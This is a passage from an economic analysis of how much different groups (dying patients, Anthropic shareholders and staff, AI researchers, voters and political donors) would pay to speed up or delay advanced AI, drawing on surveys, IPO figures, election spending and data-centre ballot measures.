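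The log-utility calculation used earlier for people who fear a catastrophe can also roughly estimate what a dying patient would pay to prevent a delay. A patient who thinks their chance of a cure is 70% if AI arrives now and 44% if it arrives in a year would give up about 90% of their wealth to prevent the delay. The average person in the example would give up 9% of their lifetime consumption to get the delay. The dollar amounts are similar: a patient with $200,000 in savings would pay $180,000, while 9% of Jones's $1.6 million is about $140,000. The patient cares far more but has no future income to offer. If cures took another five years, the patient's chances would fall to 5.7% and 3.6%, but the formula would still give 90% because it ignores the value of the patient's remaining months, which is a reason not to trust it for people close to death.

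Older people have more money to spend. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, the median net worth was about $410,000 for households headed by someone aged 65 to 74 and $39,000 for those headed by someone under 35. If older people wanted AI developed faster and younger people wanted it delayed, a dollar-weighted mean would favour the older group's preference.

### How many people want a much longer life?

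Bostrom's argument depends on people wanting the extra centuries, and many say they don't. In a 2013 survey published as *Living to 120 and Beyond*, Pew asked Americans whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. Thirty-eight percent said they would and 56% said they wouldn't, although about two thirds thought most other people would. Respondents may have imagined decades of frailty. *Great desire for extended life and health amongst the American public* (2015), by Yotam Donner and colleagues, found that most people wanted to reach 120 or more when told they would stay mentally and physically healthy.

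People's behaviour suggests that their desire for extreme longevity is usually weak. Cryonics companies freeze people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and only a few thousand people worldwide have signed up. Most people may not believe it will work, but the same disbelief would stop them from paying for faster AI. A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that societies would give extreme longevity some priority if ordinary people wanted it, and that they give it none. This slightly overstates the case, since governments fund a good deal of research on the diseases of old age, but few voters ask for centuries of extra life.

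### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65, objects that Bostrom replaces people's preferences with their life expectancy. In *Full speed ahead!*, he predicts that if the average person were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would think the question mad rather than name 95%, 20% or even 1%. He calls it paternalism to insist that such people are confused about what they want. He cites no survey for his prediction, but it fits the majorities who favor slowing AI better than Bostrom's model does.

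This objection matters a great deal for willingness to pay, which measures what people want rather than what would prolong their lives. Many people would give something up for their children's future or for the survival of humanity, and Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out. One reader recalculated his results on the assumption that people would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The eight-month wait in Bostrom's example became 11 years, and an immediate launch was no longer the best choice for any combination of risk and safety progress in his table. Someone with one year left, however, might be less willing to give up a tenth of their chance of a longer life than someone with 1,120 expected years.

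Häggström also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. A vote would protect people from a gamble they never agreed to, but it would also let a mildly worried majority outvote a minority of dying people who want AI sooner.

Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also complained that Bostrom treats superintelligence as almost the only route to longer life. He does model a fall in death rates from other medical advances, which makes the best wait longer, but he doesn't estimate how likely those advances are. One critic concluded that the paper takes the point of view of someone over 60 with cancer and no family. That is a fair criticism of a policy for everyone, but such a person is also the one who should value faster AI development most.

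Another reader compared a 97% chance that everyone dies with a policy that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Life expectancy is the same in both cases, and nearly everyone would find the policy monstrous. Bostrom replied that the go/no-go test shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people at random may differ morally from letting technology advance. He also said he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily.

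### How large is the group?

About three million Americans die each year, or 0.9% of the population. If half of them know a year in advance that they are likely to die, and half of those both believe that AI could save them and would pay for it to come sooner, the group is a little over 0.2% of the population. Both fractions are guesses, and the second is probably too high, since few people of any age say that AI is moving too slowly. If each person in the group would pay $100,000, they would add roughly $200 to the population's mean value of speed. Including people with longer illnesses could make the group several times larger.

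Healthy people who hope to escape ageing are harder to count. The 38% who told Pew they would accept treatment to live to 120 are an upper limit on casual interest, and the few thousand who have signed up for cryonics are closer to the number who have spent money on the idea. Young enthusiasts also have less reason to hurry than patients. In the simplified model, with a p(doom) of 15% and hazards that rise with age as above, a 30-year-old who wants to live for centuries does best to wait more than ten years.

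## What do investors and developers want, and what do money and votes reveal?

The people who own and build AI companies stand to gain more money from fast AI development than anyone else, but not all of them want it. AI researchers are split over the pace, and leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed limits on it. Political spending doesn't show clearly what they would pay for speed, because a company may also spend to beat its rivals or to get lighter rules. Voters have opposed data centres almost everywhere they had the chance, but mostly for local reasons.

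### What a year's speed-up is worth to shareholders

On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record. It ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Nvidia, which designs the chips that much of AI runs on, was worth $3.6 trillion.

Shares are worth what investors expect the company to earn, with later profits counting for less. If investors discount profits by 10% a year, faster AI development that brought the same profits a year sooner would make the shares worth 10% more. For Anthropic's shareholders, that would be a gain of about $175 billion.

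A small number of people would get much of that. Cameron (2026) reports in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that staff held equity worth over $270 billion at the closing price, about 15% of the company. Anthropic had around 5,300 employees, so the average is about $51 million each, or somewhat less if former employees hold part of the total. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million, so the median employee probably has about that much. Each of the seven co-founders has more than $20 billion. They plan to give away 80% of it, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

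| Holder of Anthropic shares | Value of the shares | Gain if the same profits came a year sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founder | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| Co-founder, counting only the fifth they plan to keep | $4 billion | $400 million |
| Average employee | $51 million | $5.1 million |
| Employee in the middle | $10 million | $1 million |
| Small investor | $1,000 | $100 |

Even the employee in the middle would gain over five times what the dying patient with $200,000 in savings could pay to prevent a delay.

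Ordinary investors have a much smaller stake. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside for them up to 20% of the shares it sold. That comes to about 1% of the company. Many more people own AI shares through pensions and index funds, but according to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%. The financial gains from speed therefore raise the mean value of speed a good deal but hardly affect the median.

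These estimates depend on the share price, which may be wrong. Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor at Oxford, told Cameron that a 17% gain on the first day was about average for an American flotation and was weak evidence of demand for AI. He also doubted that the company was worth $2 trillion, its value at the day's peak, because it had only just begun to make an operating profit and its margins were thin. If the shares lost half their value, every gain in the table would halve, but the founders and staff would still have a great deal at stake.

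Investment in AI is weaker evidence of a wish for speed. Analysts quoted by Cameron expect companies to spend $3–4 trillion on AI equipment and buildings over the next few years. But investors expect a profit, so the spending doesn't show that they would give up anything to get AI sooner.

### Shareholders can die too

A person who gains from AI shares also loses from an AI catastrophe, and wealth gives them more to lose. The log-utility model used earlier for people who fear a catastrophe can weigh the gain against the loss. The employee with $10 million in shares has $11.6 million in total if we add the $1.6 million of lifetime consumption that Jones assumes for an average American. A year's speed-up would make this person about 9% richer. If they start with a p(doom) of 10%, they should still refuse a speed-up that raises the risk of extinction by more than 0.9 percentage points.

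For a co-founder with $20 billion, the limit is lower, at just over half a percentage point, because another $2 billion would add little to their life. If a year's delay cut the 10% risk by one percentage point, both of them should prefer the delay to the money. People in the industry who think the risk is close to zero have no such reason to wait. So we can't infer what someone wants from their shares without knowing their p(doom), and prominent people in AI give very different estimates.

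### What developers say they want

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's August 2026 survey of its own staff with responses from US adults. Ninety-one percent of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

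The survey did not ask how fast people wanted AI to develop. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, lists the survey's five subjects as what AI can do, how widely people will use it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. It reports samples of 1,334 staff (about a quarter of the company) and 10,980 US adults.

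The answers do suggest that staff have more reason to care about the pace. The researchers entered each person's expectations into an economic model, which gave US GDP growth in 2030 of 17.1% for the median member of staff and 5.4% for the median US adult. If growth would otherwise be 2%, delaying that faster growth by a year would cost about 15% of GDP by the staff's expectations and 3% by the public's. But someone who expects AI to become so powerful so soon may also find it more frightening, so we can't tell from the survey which way the staff lean.

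In its 2023 survey, in which AI researchers gave a median p(doom) of 5%, AI Impacts asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose a faster rate, including 16% who chose "much faster". About 35% chose a slower rate, including 5% who chose "much slower", and 27% chose the current one. Strong answers therefore leaned towards speed, the reverse of the pattern in the general public. The median answer was the current rate, but the mean was slightly faster if each step on the scale counts equally, which is a pro-speed skew.

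That survey is three years old, and AI has advanced enormously since then. It also covered people who publish at leading AI conferences, many of whom don't work at the companies building the most advanced systems. Still, its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that developers as a group are desperate for faster development. In Field's smaller survey, safety researchers mostly wanted artificial general intelligence to come later.

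### Why a company might race and want a slowdown

Even leaders of companies building the most advanced AI have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a more specific proposal, made on November 30, 2026, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. AI companies would agree on how far their systems may surpass human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

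OpenAI suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it.

A company gives up little by proposing a slowdown until the proposal becomes binding, and it can have commercial reasons to make one. A cap on AI capability, for example, holds back the leading company and lets the others catch up. But a company can also sincerely want everyone to slow down while it goes as fast as it can. Suppose two AI companies are each worth $100 billion if both race, and $110 billion if both slow down, because a slower pace is safer. If only one slows down, it is worth $70 billion and its rival $130 billion.

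Each company is better off racing, whatever the other does. If the rival races, racing is worth $100 billion and slowing down $70 billion. If the rival slows down, racing is worth $130 billion and slowing down $110 billion. So both race, though each would pay up to $10 billion for an agreement that made both slow down. Their value of speed is therefore negative, because it concerns when advanced AI arrives for everyone, not which company builds it first. Someone who looked only at their spending would wrongly conclude that they wanted AI as soon as possible.

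Real companies may not have these payoffs. Some may be worth more if everyone races, and people who own shares in the whole industry care less about who wins. Still, the example shows why companies' spending on a race is poor evidence that they want a race.

### Election spending

Election spending looks like a more direct test, because some of it supports AI regulation and some opposes it. Most of the AI industry's money in the 2026 midterm elections came from two networks of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't coordinate their spending with candidates. One network, Leading the Future, is backed by technology executives and investors who push for rapid AI development and lighter regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The other, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its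 non-profit arm, Public First Action, opposes federal attempts to block state rules unless adequate federal safeguards replace them, according to the radio station WYSU (2026).

Leading the Future's biggest donors include Brockman and his wife Anna, as well as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anthropic gave $20 million to the non-profit Public First Action and was its only disclosed donor as of February (Axios, 2026, *The AI influence network's power players*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

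| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Rapid development, light regulation, one national rulebook | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Spent by about June 22, 2026 | $23.5 million | $18.9 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The June figure for Leading the Future comes from WYSU. The one for Public First comes from an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, but it seems about right, since the two figures add up to $42.4 million and CNBC (2026) found that the networks had spent at least $44 million by the end of June.

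The two sides had therefore spent similar amounts, even though Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). According to the anonymous tracker, Meta had also put $65 million into two other committees, which had not spent any of it. Pro-industry donors evidently had more money available than the other side.

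Stan reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election. That is consistent with *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which reports that AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $250 million, $170 million of it from cryptocurrency. The AI money was about 2% of all outside spending on federal races, which *Did the money win?* (PaidForPolitics, 2026) puts at roughly $4 billion.

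### What the results say about AI

The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's main AI safety law, as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Sledge puts the two sides' combined spending at $21.3 million. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result doesn't show that voters there wanted faster AI development.

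Leading the Future then became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, according to a WIRED report that Stan cites. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

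Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, but Republicans did badly overall that night, so these losses reveal little about AI. According to PaidForPolitics, SLF PAC, the main Republican group for Senate races, spent $345 million on races with a known result, and only 3% of that went to helping the winner.

Leading the Future's retreat from competitive races is more informative. Its staff had good reason to find out what voters thought of its cause, and they evidently decided that its support would be most useful to candidates who were likely to win anyway. This fits polls showing that few people want faster AI development, but it doesn't show how strongly people feel.

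### What the donors were buying

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI developers and their leaders have a clear interest in how governments regulate AI. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies (including Anthropic), executives and investors to political groups connected with the industry. Much of that spending could make sense even for a donor who doesn't care when advanced AI arrives, because a company that has to follow one national law instead of 50 state laws saves money at any pace of development.

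Brockman is the clearest example. He and his wife were among the largest donors to a network that pushes for rapid development, but in November he proposed limits on how capable AI may become. He may have changed his mind, or he may want few rules for today's products and strict ones for superintelligence. The second position is consistent, but a simple scale from slow to fast can't describe it.

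Anthropic's position is just as mixed. It pays for a campaign for stricter rules, but according to Tsoukalas it has also committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power. Some competitors would presumably say it wants rules that would hurt them more than itself. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave Public First Action millions of dollars on condition that none of the money went to elections. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, and the anonymous tracker reports another $30 million from undisclosed sources. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the money behind the campaign for caution came from people who fear a catastrophe.

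Public First's spending can't be used to measure ordinary people's concern. Its largest known donor is an AI company, some of Leading the Future's backers are AI companies too, and much of the contest was between rival groups of insiders. Public First also campaigns for safeguards, which would slow AI only if they took time to build or if companies failed to meet them. Leading the Future's money is somewhat better evidence of what donors want on speed, because rapid development is one of the group's declared aims.

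### Lobbying and philanthropy

Less money goes to lobbying than to elections, and the purpose of lobbying is even harder to identify. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $3.53 million, compared with about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled and Anthropic's had nearly tripled, and that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

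The timing suggests that companies were responding to political threats. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that spending jumped in the third quarter as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. The totals also cover everything a company lobbies about, and Google and Meta have lobbied for years over privacy, competition and children's safety. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counts $20 million from 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first quarter, but its title refers to lawsuits rather than the pace of AI.

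Donations to AI safety research are closer to a pure sacrifice, since donors usually get no product or favourable law in return. By 2023 the largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), was giving tens of millions of dollars a year to this work. Donors could soon give far more. Inquisitr reports that Anthropic, its founders and its staff could provide $156 billion for charity, partly through a new fund that will hold 5% of the company's shares. If 1% of that money went to AI safety, the donations would total about 20 times what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 congressional elections.

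But people who made such donations wouldn't necessarily want to delay AI. Many people fund safety research because they hope it will let AI go ahead sooner without a disaster. And donors whose money comes from Anthropic shares would have more to give to safety if the company succeeded, so they have a reason to want it to grow.

### Ballot measures on data centres

Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters decided 41 local measures on data centres on November 3, 2026, and supported restrictions or bans in all but one. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five of its communities, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans, and four others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. One Wisconsin community now requires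 voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

A vote of this kind is better evidence than a poll answer, because a town that bans a data centre gives up jobs and property tax revenue. The results also match the firm local opposition that Annenberg found. But the communities weren't a random sample of the country. Opponents were more likely to put a question on the ballot where they thought they could win, and some of the measures were only advisory.

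The bigger problem, as with the polls on data centres, is that many voters had local reasons. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, describes worries about electricity costs, local control and the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure. Only the last has much to do with the pace of AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought over these problems for years. A ban in Piqua also does little to address fears of extinction from AI if the company builds in the next county instead.

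Trapnell cites a statewide poll from October in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Companies would find a statewide ban harder to avoid than a local one, especially in Ohio, which ranks fifth for the number of data centre projects. If enough states passed one, AI would slow down whether or not voters intended it. So the campaign against data centres may matter more for the pace of AI than for measuring how people feel about it.

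### Petitions and protests

People can also show what they want by giving their time. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed. That is a lot for a statement about AI, but signing takes a minute, and 100,000 people is equivalent to only about 0.04% of the US adult population.

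Protests take more effort and attract fewer people. A photograph in Cameron's article shows a crowd demonstrating outside the Nasdaq building on the day of Anthropic's flotation, and one in Fortune's article shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, demanding that the company stop trying to build more powerful AI, and two others did the same outside Google DeepMind's office in London. Someone who stops eating for weeks plainly cares a great deal, but we can't learn much about a population from three people.

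Nobody seems to have gone on hunger strike for faster AI, perhaps because companies are already building it quickly. But dying people have protested against delay before. In October 1988, more than a thousand supporters of the AIDS group ACT UP surrounded the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand quicker access to experimental drugs. Unlike those protesters, patients who hope AI will cure them so far have no specific drug to demand and no agency holding it up. That could change quickly if a government paused AI development just as AI began to produce cures.

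### Why people spend so little on something they care about

All of these sums are tiny compared with the stakes. AI super PACs spent $79 million on the congressional elections, less than a two-thousandth of the $175 billion that a year's speed-up would be worth to Anthropic's shareholders alone. Companies in American politics normally spend very little on campaigns compared with the value of the government decisions that affect them, as Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder pointed out in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). One likely reason is that money often doesn't change the decision, as Leading the Future discovered.

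*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives a further reason that applies to ordinary people. Everyone benefits from a policy change whether or not they contributed to it, so each person does best to let others contribute. Economists call this free-riding.

Suppose $100 million of campaigning would raise the chance of a year's delay by ten percentage points, so that each dollar raises it by one in a billion. To someone who would pay $50,000 for the delay, the effect of donating a dollar is worth a two-hundredth of a cent, so they keep the dollar. Now suppose 63% of American adults would each pay $20 for the delay. Together they value it at about $3.4 billion, and a ten-point increase in its chance at $340 million. The campaign is worth more to them as a group than the $100 million it costs, but none of them gains by contributing.

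A billionaire could profit from spending the same sum to speed up AI development. If $100 million raised the chance of a year's speed-up by ten percentage points, a co-founder with $20 billion in shares would get back an expected $2 for every dollar donated. Anyone with more than $10 billion in shares would expect to profit even if they paid for the whole campaign. The two sides can therefore spend equally even when their total concern is very unequal, and spending understates the concern of large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

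Donors who care about other people have less reason to free-ride. If a donor thinks that delaying AI by a year costs $1 billion and is worth $1 to each of the world's eight billion people, each dollar given buys $8 of benefit. Donors who want to save humanity can reason this way, and so can those who believe that faster AI would save millions of patients. Their gifts therefore reflect how much they care about others as well as what they would pay for themselves.

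Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder found that most campaign money came from individuals, usually in modest amounts, and concluded that people give mainly because they like taking part in politics. If the public's unease about AI is strong, groups campaigning for a slowdown should be able to raise money in the same way. The number of small gifts they get, compared with environmental or gun-rights groups of a similar size, would be better evidence about the typical opponent of fast AI than what Anthropic or Andreessen spends.

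## When willingness to pay is added up, does the mean lie above or below the median?

The mean could lie above or below the median. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample what they would pay for advanced AI to arrive a year sooner or later, so any estimate of the mean depends on guesses about a few small groups that may care very strongly. Some guesses put the American mean at about $1,000 a person in favour of speed, and others put it at about $1,000 in favour of delay, while the median stays between −$20 and −$200.

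### How to price something nobody sells

In contingent valuation, researchers describe a change, name a price and ask people whether they would pay it. *Willingness to Pay for Basic Research* (Catalano, Florio and Giffoni, 2016) reports interviews with 1,022 students at five European universities about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator whose discoveries have no known practical use. Fourteen percent would make a single payment of €30 to support it. But when the students could choose an annual payment for 30 years, 43% chose the highest option, €2 a year, or €60 in total. A survey might likewise find more demand for a year's delay in AI if it proposed a small monthly charge instead of asking for the whole sum at once.

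The result also depends on how unsure people are counted. Thirty-seven percent of the students didn't know whether they would pay the €30. The share who would pay is 14% if the unsure students are counted as refusals and 23% if they are left out. In polls on the pace of AI that offer a "not sure" option, 12–16% of people usually choose it, and more would probably do so if the question were about money.

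The main alternative is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. If one of the features is money, researchers can work out a price for the others. In *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2026) had people in eight countries choose between imaginary societies. Raising a respondent's own income by the national average made them 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to choose a society. Lowering the share of days on which people feel unsafe by 2.5 percentage points raised that likelihood by about one point, so that much safety is worth very roughly 3–5% of the average income.

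The same method would work for AI, with the arrival date as a feature. Hypothetically, if delaying arrival by a year made people two percentage points more likely to choose a society, and cutting their income by $1,000 made them four points less likely, a year's delay would be worth $500 to the average respondent. Existing experiments on AI leave out the price, the date or both.

### What people would give up for caution

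Some surveys test whether people would give up something other than money. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of US adults in a 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Nine percent wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. But slower development isn't a sacrifice for people who already think AI is moving too fast.

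Losing the lead to China is a better test, because 79% of respondents in the Gallup survey thought it important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the US might lose its lead, and among Republicans, supporters of regulation still outnumbered opponents. However, voters were choosing between rules, not arrival dates for AI.

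How much people want a delay also depends on what they would get instead. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63% of likely voters chose a ban on more powerful AI until research proves it safe, while 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose the ban. Someone might pay $500 for a year's delay if the alternative is AI without safeguards, but nothing if it is AI with good ones, so a survey question about willingness to pay would have to specify the alternative.

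In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first ones 44%, a 12-point difference that was about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US. In China it was small enough to be due to chance.

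An average of this kind partly reflects how much people care. Someone who cares about little except safety picks the safer proposal every time, while someone with a mild preference for innovation often chooses based on the other features. Scott Abramson, Korhan Koçak and Asya Magazinnik pointed out in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (2022) that the average can therefore favour a feature that most people dislike. A large and passionate minority in favour of innovation should have pulled the result in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment towards innovation, but there is little sign of that. The experiment can't rule out a tiny group with huge stakes, though, because a billionaire who always picks innovation counts the same as a student who does.

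Signing a petition takes a little more effort than answering a survey. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them three petitions on Change.org. The optimistic petition called for policies to promote AI and automation, the pessimistic one called for policies to protect workers from them, and the balanced one called for both. Among people who had not first read a political message about AI, 17% said they would sign the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one.

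Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign a petition. Of these, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 1.4 to one among those who said they would sign, but by three to one among those who did. This suggests that the pessimists cared more, although only about 40 people signed the optimistic petition, and most of the sample had read a message that may have influenced them. The petitions were also mostly about jobs, and someone who wants to protect workers doesn't necessarily want AI to arrive later.

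### People who need speed may not want it most

A study of welfare benefits suggests that the people who gain most from speed do not necessarily accept the most risk to get it. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the US and UK about AI systems that process claims faster but wrongly reject more of them. On average, a representative US sample would accept an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved.

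A further experiment involved 800 Americans, half of them benefit claimants. Claimants would accept 0.2 points of extra error for each percentage point of speed, while non-claimants would accept 0.3. Both groups minded errors about equally, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight, even though they would be the ones waiting for the money. When non-claimants predicted claimants' answers, they overestimated how willing claimants were to let AI decide, and in the UK they did so even when they were paid for accurate predictions.

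A welfare office's speed is very different from that of AI development, but terminally ill people are in a similar position to the claimants, since they have the most to gain from speed and could also be among the first to suffer if a rushed treatment goes wrong. Healthy people's guesses about what they would pay, including the ones used below, may be too high.

### Dollar figures for related things

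The best data on what AI is worth to ordinary people concern the tools they already have. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly assigned sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026, the median user would have accepted about $11, but the mean was $124.50. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* attributes the gap to a small number of users who get outsized value from the tools.

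An earlier round of the survey, in July 2025, gives a rough idea of what a year's progress is worth to users. Between the two rounds, the median rose by about $8 a month ($97 a year) and the mean by $26.50 a month ($318 a year). If the whole increase came from better tools, being stuck with the July 2025 versions for a year would have cost the average user $318, or $31 billion in total for the 99 million people then using AI. The benefits of recent progress therefore seem to be skewed towards a minority, which would pull the mean value of speed above the median.

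The $31 billion figure is shaky because users may have grown more dependent on the tools. It also doesn't measure fears about future AI, and many people who use a chatbot every day would still like the next generation to arrive later.

In January 2026, a POLITICO poll of 2,093 adults found that 37% would support a data centre near their home and 28% would oppose it. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that support fell to 23% if the data centre added $5 a month to people's energy bills and to 12% if it added $50. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that support halved at $10 a month. The median supporter would therefore pay between $60 and $120 a year.

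Opponents named much larger sums in a June survey of more than 3,200 adults, which University of Virginia researchers conducted for the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). The researchers asked everyone who did not support a local data centre what one-time tax rebate would change their mind. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million.

People would pay some of this money to protect their local quality of life. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) describes a survey in which worries about local quality of life mattered twice as much as electricity prices in explaining support for data centres. The AI industry's reputation also matters. The researchers in Virginia later compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills in a randomised experiment. The National Security Institute's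 *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) concludes that people judge the other facilities on their own pros and cons, but judge a data centre by their view of the AI industry as a whole.

### Who has to pay whom?

A one-time payment of $10,000 is equivalent to about $500 a year at 5% interest, or four to eight times what the typical supporter would pay. But supporters said what they would pay, while opponents said what they would accept, and people nearly always ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 2002) found that willingness to accept (WTA) averaged about seven times willingness to pay (WTP) across 45 studies. A gap of that size could account for the whole difference between the two sides, so these figures alone don't show that opponents care more.

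Limited means are one cause of the gap. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that it can also become very large when money can't buy a good substitute for what a person loses. Money can fully compensate investors for losing a year's profits, but not someone who loses their only chance of a cure or someone who expects AI to kill their children.

Asking prices in surveys can also be inflated. In *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022), the median survey respondent wanted $3,723 to accept a permanent 30% slowdown of their device, but the median in a simulation study was $823. People can't try superintelligence beforehand, so such errors would be hard to correct.

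The choice between measuring willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept compensation (WTA) depends on who is entitled to what. If the present pace is the starting point and someone proposes a year's delay, worried people would have to pay for it, and investors and patients would be owed compensation. A proposal to speed AI up by a year would reverse these roles, so the same feelings can produce very different totals in the two cases.

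### What to do with enormous answers

A few absurd answers can make a mean useless. In *Data Center Public Sentiment*, an undated analysis that seems to use an early part of the Virginia data, one respondent asked for a number of dollars with 308 zeros, and that answer alone determines the mean.

| Treatment of the highest asking prices | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them all | $4 × 10³⁰⁴ | $5,000 |
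| Leave out answers above $1 billion | $21 million | $2,500 |
| Leave out answers above $1 million | $98,000 | $1,000 |
| Count answers above $1 million as $1 million | $215,000 | $5,000 |

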